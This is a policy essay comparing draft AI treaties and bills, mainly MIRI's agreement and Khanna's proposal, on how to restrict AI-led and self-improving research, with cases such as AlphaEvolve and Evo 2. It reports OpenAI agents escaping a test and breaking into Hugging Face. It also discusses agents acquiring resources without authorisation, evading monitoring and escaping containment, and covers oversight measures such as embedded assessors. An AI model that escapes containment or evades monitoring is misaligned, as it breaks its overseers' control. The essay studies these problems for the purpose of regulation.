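Unauthorised acquisition barely shows up in computing records, because opening an account or guessing a password takes almost no computing power. A model that spread to household devices would be running outside the monitored facilities. Network logs, payment records and reports from the people affected provide better evidence. For example, a security alert revealed the UK AI Security Institute's July incident.

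Most of the evidence about AI-led research is inside companies, in work records and decisions about how to divide chips between projects. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to check such evidence, with access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. A treaty could require the same of every frontier developer, provided developers could not withhold the most important evidence.

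Another option is a rule that does not depend on classifying the work. Faisal reports that Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. Inspectors would only need to establish whether the company's researchers and agents had access to the model during the wait, and access logs are much easier to check than the purpose of a million requests.

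## How drafts word the ban and its exemptions

Access logs can show whether a company kept a new model away from its research agents for the required number of days, but which research is forbidden depends on the treaty's wording. The most detailed wording so far is in MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues. Its limits on training compute are numbers, which states might think too low but could hardly interpret differently, while its limits on research depend on phrases such as "materially advance", whose meaning states could argue about for years.

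### Superintelligence as a legal term

Article I obliges states not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows how much more AI progress would produce it, so states must also prevent activities that "materially advance toward" it. Scher and colleagues contrast this wording with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people. A ban worded like that would not cover a developer who created superintelligence by accident.

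Article II defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test whether a system meets that definition. The result would also depend on the world's defences, since the same system might meet the definition while vaccine production was slow and no longer meet it a few years later, once production had sped up.

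In practice, inspectors would rely on a presumption in the same article that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. A bank that trained a fraud detector above the limits without permission would be in the same legal position as a secret superintelligence project.

The agreement defines AI very broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and that a final text should clearly exclude obviously safe software, such as spellcheckers. They did not want to limit the definition to machine learning, because researchers could then escape the ban by inventing another kind of AI.

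### What Article VIII restricts and permits

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it takes
- distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that evade the compute limits
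- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Application-specific research is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". The examples are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

The agreement states this condition in two ways. The first paragraph of Article VIII leaves application-specific work unrestricted unless it advances general capabilities "toward ASI levels". The second paragraph, which contains the permission, omits those words. The drafters' commentary is stricter than either paragraph because it treats research as restricted if it advances AI capabilities or performance at all.

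Suppose a hospital team is training a model to read pathology reports and finds a data-cleaning method that would improve any language model by 2 percent. The first paragraph does not restrict this work, because a 2 percent improvement is nowhere near superintelligence. The second paragraph does not exempt it, because the method advances general capabilities slightly. Under the commentary's interpretation, the work is restricted. A real treaty would have to choose one of these standards.

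Restricted research is either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue, but the state must monitor it and make it available for international review. States must stop prohibited research and must not assist it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The full list of banned assistance is long because a company in one country could hire a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would then be responsible for its own part.

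The Research Controls division of the agreement's technical body decides which research is controlled and which is prohibited. Every member state sends a representative to it. The division interprets the boundary of restricted research and can propose moving it. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general can move the boundary at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs approval from an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto.

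The United States and China have the most expertise, and no agreement would work without them, but they also have the largest AI industries. If they disagreed about a new training method, the old boundary would remain in force, and a Swiss drug company wanting a ruling would have to wait until they agreed.

### The broader ban in the earlier draft

MIRI published an earlier version of the agreement to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The research ban in Article VIII of that version covers much more than the ban in the later one. The voting rules and compute limits are in the book's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

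| Subject | Book draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricts any improvement in the capabilities of AI or in the efficiency of developing or using it | Restricts only significant gains toward superintelligence or dramatic savings in computing |
| Distributed training | Restricts all of it, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricts methods that would escape monitoring or the compute limits |
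| AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research | Restricts research that materially advances toward superintelligence |
| AI chips | Restricts better designs and manufacturing | The same |
| Application-specific research | No general permission | Permitted if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Who can change the boundary for good | A council of 15 states, by majority if consensus fails | The United States and China, each with a veto |

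Under the book draft, the hospital team's discovery would clearly be restricted research. The draft lists data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, and any improvement in capability or efficiency is enough to qualify. The international agency could classify the work as controlled and let it continue, but the hospital would have no right to this. The draft lets the agency exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but only from the draft's limits on training runs.

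The November wording is much better for medicine and science, but harder to enforce. Under the book draft, an inspector needs to know only whether a method is an improvement, while under the November agreement the inspector also has to judge whether the improvement is significant and whether it leads toward superintelligence. A later MIRI-style proposal, *The Closing Window* (2026), returns to simpler wording, restricting "research increasing general-purpose AI capabilities" with no requirement that the increase be large.

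### Who would have to know, and when

Researchers often cannot tell whether their work will advance general capabilities. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. Training the larger version took three and a half days on eight chips and about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a four-hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's agreement would require a report. Translation is a specific application, so a reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have approved the project, even though the transformer became one of the most important advances in general-purpose AI.

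The transformer is one of many algorithmic innovations that took little compute to develop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The agreement allows clusters of up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of eight.

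A reviewer could ask for a prediction before the project starts, but the researchers may not have one. Small experiments provide some evidence, but many ideas that work well in them fail at larger scales, and some valuable ideas show their full benefit only in large models. The best evidence would come from training a large general-purpose model with the new method, but the agreement is meant to prevent that, so reviewers would have to decide on weak evidence.

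Even good reviewers would flag a lot of harmless work. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 medical AI projects contain a method that would advance general capabilities. If reviewers catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50, then roughly 85 percent of the flagged projects are harmless. Prohibiting every flagged project would block about 50 harmless ones to stop 9, so most should be controlled instead, at least until reviewers know more.

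Scher lists several ways to collect evidence, including reviewing research plans in advance, reviewing work before publication, and using AI systems to read a company's code. Such a system might report that a program "implements a novel training algorithm". That would be useful, but novelty is easier to recognise than generality. For example, a new protein-folding algorithm might be useless for anything else.

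For training runs above 10²² operations, the agreement lets developers use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors need not predict the effects of new ones. This is the clearest rule in the agreement, but it also hinders science, because a biologist with a better method for large models could not use it until the technical body added it to the list.

### The charge of circularity

Critics can object that Article VIII is circular. It restricts research that advances toward superintelligence, but a committee decides which research that is, so the committee in effect determines what the agreement bans.

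Scher and colleagues draw on a precedent from nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on making nuclear weapons were secret as soon as the data existed, unless a commission decided otherwise. Applying this rule required everyday decisions about what it covered, which a federal agency still makes. The Research Controls division would make the same kind of decisions for AI, and researchers could ask it for a ruling.

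I think this answers the charge of circularity but not the worry behind it. Legal systems often delegate hard decisions. Courts have clarified "reasonable care" over thousands of cases, and drivers and doctors have a fair idea of what it requires. But Article VIII does not oblige the division to publish its rulings, give reasons or decide by a deadline, so researchers might never learn what its rules require in the same way. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, and American courts have never settled whether the secrecy rule is constitutional.

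The 1975 Asilomar conference, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is a better model for the wording. Biologists there agreed not to do certain genetic engineering experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. A biologist could check whether a planned experiment was one of these without predicting where the field would go.

An AI treaty could give its committee similar tests. One would require researchers to declare a specific task and would rule out broad ones such as predicting text. The transformer would have passed, since translation is specific enough. Under another, a method would fail if other researchers could make it work well in an unrelated field. The transformer would have failed that test, as it should, but so would many modest improvements that pose little danger. The transfer test would probably be best for deciding what to control, with a separate test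 of size for deciding what to prohibit.

The drafters have not yet filled this gap. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described the plan as banning AI research and called verification of the ban one of its weak points. The 2026 paper lists 28 verification methods but deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit. It is reasonable to leave that question to others, but inspectors cannot choose among the methods until they know which research is prohibited.

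### Khanna's bill

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, was planning a bill to ban AI models that recursively improve themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*. The bill would also ban models that, "on their own", alter their main goals or the controls used to contain them or shut them down. The ban would last until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency approved the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

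Khanna announced the plan with a summary before introducing a bill. The summary, as reported, doesn't define recursive self-improvement or exempt medicine or science. The ban's scope would depend largely on whether "on their own" applies to self-improvement too. If it does, developers might escape the ban by having an engineer formally approve each step. If it doesn't, the ban might cover any model that helps to build its successor, which now includes most frontier models.

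Article VIII of MIRI's agreement would restrict research with certain results, whether people or AI systems do it, while Khanna's bill would ban models that do certain things. If a human researcher discovered a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models, only MIRI's agreement would restrict the work. If AI agents ran an entire research programme that produced only small gains, MIRI's agreement might permit it, but Khanna's bill might still ban it.

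Khanna's summary also touches on autonomous resource acquisition, because the new agency would set controls to stop models from escaping AI companies and roaming the internet. Articles IV to VIII of MIRI's agreement contain no similar controls, and an existing agent that opened accounts and rented servers without authorization would be neither training a model nor doing restricted research.

### Other American bills

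Most other American proposals either define whom they cover and leave the forbidden activity vague, or define a level of harm. The SAFE AI Act would apply to developers of frontier AI. Its sponsors released an outline in November, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement doesn't define that phrase or "frontier", and it exempts no uses. The bill may not need exemptions, because it would regulate developers' conduct rather than ban a category of research.

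Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, Transformer reported in December. Medical and scientific models would need an exemption from such a law only if they counted as advanced. But a release requirement would not by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to automate its own research.

The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, defines a frontier developer partly by revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even without an exemption for science, a revenue test would spare most university laboratories, but it would also spare a small company with an unusually efficient training method. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also lists "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model" among its defined terms.

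Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold of harm for blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nearly all medical AI would fall below this threshold. But officials would have to predict the harm before it happened, and the rule might not cover a model that speeds up AI research, because such a model threatens nobody directly.

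Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban avoids the question of when to lift it, but makes the definition of superintelligence matter even more.

Congress could leave definitions to an agency, but the agency might take years to write them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this complaint about another federal framework, whose rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability use the term "severe risk" without defining it. The framework would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop ways to evaluate recursive self-improvement later, together with the companies it would evaluate. The institute points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the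 government had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

California may try a limit that allows some AI self-improvement. On December 7, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could use for recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which sounds stricter than a cap.

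Under a cap, a company would not break the law because of one misclassified experiment, but someone would still have to decide which jobs count toward the cap. The number of chips allowed would also grow with the company. Under a 10 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 for self-improvement, and 30,000 once it had 300,000. The office would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the limit at 10,000 chips.

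### A biology model above the compute limit

Suppose the developers of Evo 2, the biological design tool, want to train a successor with the same amount of computing to design viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria. Article VIII of the November agreement appears to permit the research, because it lists drug discovery. But the training run would be more than twice the size that Article IV allows, and permission to do the research does not lift that limit. The developers would need a separate exemption from the technical body. Article IV allows such exemptions for medical technology, among other things.

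The whitelist of approved techniques might also block a successor to Evo 2. Evo 2 uses a network design called StripedHyena 2, which trained up to three times faster than a comparable transformer on very long sequences. If the successor used another new design, Article IV would forbid that design until the technical body approved it, even if the body had already exempted the training run from the compute limit.

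The new design could itself be restricted research. An earlier StripedHyena model was a language model, so this family of designs is not limited to biology. The book draft would restrict any efficiency gain like the new design's threefold gain on long sequences. Under the November agreement, the division would have to decide whether that gain was "dramatic" and whether a method developed for DNA counts as a method for training general-purpose systems.

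Khanna's ban on self-improvement would not apply to the model, which designs genomes rather than AI. His proposed agency would also license model training, but it would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The SAFE AI Act would probably not apply either if "frontier" meant roughly what it means in California, because California's threshold is far above the size of this training run.

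These answers all have little to do with the main danger of such a model, which is that someone could use it to design a pathogen. MIRI's permission for drug discovery depends on whether the research advances general capabilities, not on whether someone could misuse the results.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve, its agent for discovering algorithms, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. The same agent cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent.

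The November agreement would allow mathematicians to run the existing agent, since it permits inference on existing models. The training improvement is harder to classify. At the historical rate, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of algorithmic progress. That is hardly "dramatic", so the agreement would probably leave it unrestricted. But about 110 such savings would add up to a year, and an agent could look for them continuously. The division would miss this cumulative effect if it judged each improvement separately, so it would need to judge the whole programme.

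The book draft would restrict even the 1 percent saving, because it covers any gain in the efficiency of AI development. It would not restrict most of the mathematics.

The texts also differ on improvements to AlphaEvolve itself. Both MIRI drafts exclude techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Much of AlphaEvolve is software that prompts Gemini and tests its answers, so improvements to that software would fall outside the definition. But the commentary on the November agreement's Article VIII would extend the ban to advances in the algorithms used in inference, which could include these improvements.

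Khanna's bill might ban AlphaEvolve altogether. Its Gemini models helped make Gemini's training faster, which is recursive self-improvement on a loose definition. Under that definition, the ban would apply to all uses of the model, including mathematics, until the agency approved the activity. MIRI's agreement would at most restrict the work on training code and would still allow the mathematics. To enforce that distinction, an inspector would need to know what Google's engineers had asked the agent to do.

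### AI agents doing safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) described AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models with public weights. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

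Article VIII of the November agreement has no exemption for safety research. Article IV mentions safety evaluations as a possible exemption from its limits on training, but evaluating a model is different from training it to be more honest. The agents' project would probably be legal anyway, because a less deceptive model is not necessarily more capable, and small models may stay below the compute limits.

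Safety research sometimes increases capabilities. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback largely to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A reviewer applying Article VIII would have had no guidance on how to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in usefulness.

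Elsewhere in their paper, Scher and colleagues argue against relying on automated safety research to shorten a halt, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy. That is a good reason for caution, but no article of their agreement forbids the work. They also suggest a strong record of safety research as a condition for lifting the restrictions, so leaving automated safety research out of the permitted list looks like an oversight.

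Khanna's ban could apply to this kind of research just when it became useful. The agents changed other models, so they did not change their own core objectives. But if Claude agents found a way to make models more honest, and Anthropic let them use it to train the next Claude, that might count as recursive self-improvement, and perhaps as an AI changing its own objectives. The agency could approve such a project, but only after the agency had been set up and safeguards were in place.

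| Case | Book draft | November agreement | Khanna's summary | SAFE AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model above 10²⁴ operations | Banned without an exemption | Research permitted, training banned without an exemption | Self-improvement ban does not apply | Probably not covered |
| AlphaEvolve, used for mathematics | Mostly allowed | Allowed | Possibly banned with the model | No ban stated |
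| AlphaEvolve, used to speed up AI training | Restricted | Probably unrestricted if each gain is small | Possibly banned | No ban stated |
| Agents doing safety research on small models | Restricted if capabilities or efficiency improve | Unclear, probably allowed | Probably allowed, unless they train their successors | No ban stated |

These differences come partly from what each text requires when it is unclear whether its restrictions apply. Article VIII of the November agreement restricts "only" research that meets its test, so a researcher can presumably continue until the division objects, but above the compute limits a developer needs permission first. Khanna's ban would require approval for anything that counts as self-improvement.

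A treaty could deliberately use both defaults. Application-specific projects that use known methods could proceed without review, while AI-led research on training general-purpose models would need approval. Safety research would belong in the controlled category because it is too valuable to ban but overlaps too much with capabilities research to go unmonitored. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve would then follow different rules from engineers using it for model training.

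## Supervised experiments and the lifting of restrictions

A treaty that requires approval for AI-led research must specify who grants it and on what conditions. It also needs a way to relax its rules if the danger decreases.

### Approval case by case

Article IV of MIRI's November agreement has the most detailed approval procedure so far, although it covers only training runs, not research in general. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model to predict which cancers will spread, using tissue slides and patient records. The run takes 5 × 10²² operations, which is five times the agreement's threshold for monitoring and a twentieth of its threshold for a ban. On 64 H100 chips at half their peak speed, it would last about 18 days.

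The hospitals' government first reports the run to the agreement's technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. The body's staff look at the patient records under supervision, on site or through a secure system that logs their access. If the hospitals withhold too much, the technical body can refuse the run. Inspectors from the United States and China then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. Both have to consent in writing, and either can insist on changes.

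Once training starts, the hospitals can make small adjustments that the technical body approved beforehand. The technical body can ask for copies of the half-trained model, and it can pause the run if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

The technical body could also grant the hospitals a medical exemption, unless the United States or China vetoed it. The exemption could give the hospitals a presumption of approval, so inspectors would probably need a reason to refuse. With an exemption, a run above 10²⁴ operations would be supervised instead of banned.

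This procedure would probably catch a medical project that was a cover for something else, because inspectors see the code and data before training begins, but it could cause long delays. Under MIRI's earlier draft, a project was approved if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period. The November text has no deadline, so an 18-day run could wait for months, and a dispute between the United States and China could delay runs at hospitals in Brazil. Setting a deadline for medical runs that use known methods would reduce safety only slightly.

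Scher and colleagues include no comparable procedure for research. The United States and China can place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted work, but the text does not require anyone to approve an experiment before it starts. AI agents can run hundreds of experiments in a week, so a discovery may already have been made by the time anyone reviews the work.

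### One international laboratory

Another design allows the restricted work at only one institution. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Others could still build narrow models.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval, and they would have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country could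 shut the data centres down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent. All countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. If governments bought the full 23 percent, the founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to make major decisions without anyone else's votes, and no major decision could pass without the United States.

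A laboratory with this monopoly might become more powerful than most governments, and Finke doubts that many of them would want to create such a rival. Forethought warns that if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become a de facto world government. Its draft treaty is partly meant to prevent one country from gaining that position, but Forethought still lists concentrated power among its main reservations about the plan. If a treaty's restrictions could end only once a particular state had joined the laboratory, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

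Supporters can reply that nine governments with off switches would be better than the likely alternative. Scher and colleagues estimate that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the most powerful systems. The reply is less convincing when the alternative is a treaty under which nobody builds such systems.

A laboratory with a narrower monopoly would do less harm to medicine. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes reserving for the international project only those training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are also aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing something like an engineered pathogen. Companies could train a cancer-screening model of any size. The project would audit large runs at regular intervals and might place supervisors inside the companies. This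 is feasible because so few companies can afford runs of that size.

Forethought compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though no statute describes every fraud. The comparison is imperfect because fraud requires an intention to deceive, which prosecutors can look for in a company's messages, whereas a general-purpose model can become good at AI research without anyone intending it. Forethought also acknowledges that other people might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

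Governments could create a joint laboratory in stages. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it goes well, and later merge the remaining projects into it. Agreements with adversaries would come last. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests a partnership of "bridge powers", citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. But Airbus never had a monopoly, and a partnership modeled on it would add a developer without restricting the others.

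### Research exemptions and sandboxes in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts any research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption for work before release became contentious after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. MLex (2026) reported that the European Commission thought internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such incidents. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the law can apply as soon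 as a developer puts a system to use internally. On that view, the exemption would cover testing a new agent but not using it for the company's daily research.

The Commission has begun to act without settling the question. Its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

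A treaty that copied the exemption for work before release would barely restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI), because companies use unreleased models to develop the next ones. The exemption for scientific research would suit a treaty better, but drafters would have to name the exempt fields, such as medicine and physics, and leave out AI research.

The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. The company remains liable for any harm it causes, but the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan in good faith. The authority can suspend the tests if they become too risky. Each EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by August 2026, but an amendment that summer moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment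 also lets the AI Office run a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for small companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

These sandboxes suit a start-up that has built a diagnostic tool and wants to know how to comply with the law. They do not make forbidden practices legal. An authority that let a company do restricted AI research would also need to keep the system contained and decide what happened to the resulting model, two tasks that a sandbox plan for a diagnostic tool rarely has to address.

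### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR nearly the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

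Embedded assessors can learn things that chip inspectors cannot, such as whether a person or an AI chose an experiment. They can read the research plan, ask the engineer who approved it what it was for, and compare the answer with the AI agent's logs.

METR's staff have less authority than bank examiners. They have no legal power to stop an experiment, and the company they are assessing decides how much they see. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot send them away. Scher and colleagues give two similar American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are on site.

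Redactions are also a problem. For example, Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful from its November assessment. A treaty could largely solve this by having assessors give their full evidence to the technical body in confidence and publish a redacted version. Companies would still worry about leaks to rivals, especially if the body's staff included officials from competing countries.

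### Conditions for AI-run AI research

Assessors also need a standard to judge the work against. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed one after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Its contributors came from Chinese and Western institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Montreal institute Mila. The paper defines two thresholds and what developers should have in place by the time they reach each one.

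A company reaches the lower threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do most of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching ways to evade monitoring.

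Anthropic has probably passed this threshold. If output is proportional to staff, losing half the staff would halve output, as would giving up tools that had doubled everyone's productivity, so the threshold corresponds to a twofold gain. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, research staff estimated their own gain at fourfold. The company considers that somewhat high, but the true gain would be below twofold only if the estimate were more than double the true figure.

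At the higher threshold, AI agents could improve themselves or other systems within about a year to catastrophic capabilities, meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run, and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By the time agents reach this threshold, developers should be promptly telling their home governments about any catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they only use internally. They should also be able to stop well-funded attackers, their own staff and the models themselves from stealing the software.

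Clymer and colleagues intended the thresholds to help people communicate, not to trigger rules. They warned that most of the measures would take more than two years to prepare. A treaty would need a trigger, and the lower threshold could serve as one because evaluators can estimate it from controlled trials that compare staff working with and without AI.

Companies and legislators have since adopted parts of the package, though not necessarily because of the paper. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. Anthropic checks agents' transcripts weekly, which is the kind of monitoring the paper recommends.

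The advice on human understanding has had less effect. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change, presumably including changes to safety tests. The California law also does not require anyone outside a company to approve its AI-led research before it begins.

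### How biologists restricted their own experiments

Biologists have tried pausing a line of research and resuming it under conditions. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new abilities to make toxins or resist antibiotics, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals.

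In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines the following year. For the safest experiments, ordinary laboratory practice was enough. The riskiest permitted work needed a laboratory with airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited most cultures larger than 10 litres.

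The epidemics some scientists had feared did not happen, and NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of the 1970s. By then researchers had made bacteria that produced human insulin, which American regulators approved as a medicine in 1982. The precautions delayed some research but did not prevent the main benefits.

The United States has had much more trouble with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work helped predict pandemics, while critics feared it could cause one. But the literal definition also covers adapting a flu virus to grow well in eggs, a routine step in making vaccines.

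In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause halted 21 projects, including attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed to test treatments. NIH later let 10 of the projects continue. In 2017 a review procedure replaced the pause, but it applied only to work that researchers could reasonably expect to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through it.

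A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH then halted parts of dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The replacement was due that September, but researchers were still waiting for it at the end of the year.

The early DNA guidelines were easier to apply than gain-of-function rules because they mostly classified experiments by their inputs, such as the organism the DNA came from, which a biologist already knew. Gain-of-function rules depend on an experiment's results, which reviewers have to predict. Article VIII of MIRI's agreement has the same problem. It is easier to establish beforehand whether an AI agent will choose the experiments, how large the models are and whether the agent can reach the internet.

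An AI treaty could use such facts to set containment levels of its own, for example:

| Level | Work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People train an application-specific model with known methods | A declaration, if the run is large |
| 2 | AI runs experiments that people have chosen | Complete logs and a closed network |
| 3 | AI leads research on small models | The same, plus prior approval and a resident assessor who can stop the work |
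| 4 | AI leads research on the next frontier model | A ban, or one approved facility under international control |

Anthropic's project in which agents reduced deception in small models would be at level 3. A hospital's scan reader would stay at level 1 no matter how often the hospital retrained it.

Containment is harder for software than for microbes. Biologists could weaken bacteria so that they died outside the laboratory, but developers know of no equally reliable weakness to build into a model, because someone with the weights can retrain it. An agent can also look for a way out of its test environment. NIH also had more leverage because it funded much of the research and could withdraw its grants, whereas frontier AI companies spend their own money and compete for customers.

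A good safety record is also weaker evidence of future safety in AI research. Ten years of harmless experiments with the same weakened bacterium are good evidence that the eleventh year will be harmless, but a decade of AI research would involve a succession of different models, and the next one might be able to do something that none of the others could.

### Whether supervision defeats the ban

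Every approved experiment could advance the capability that the treaty restricts. If AI agents at level 3 discover a cheaper way to train general-purpose models, inspectors can delete the models, but the researchers will still know the method. Supervision would then only slow the research down.

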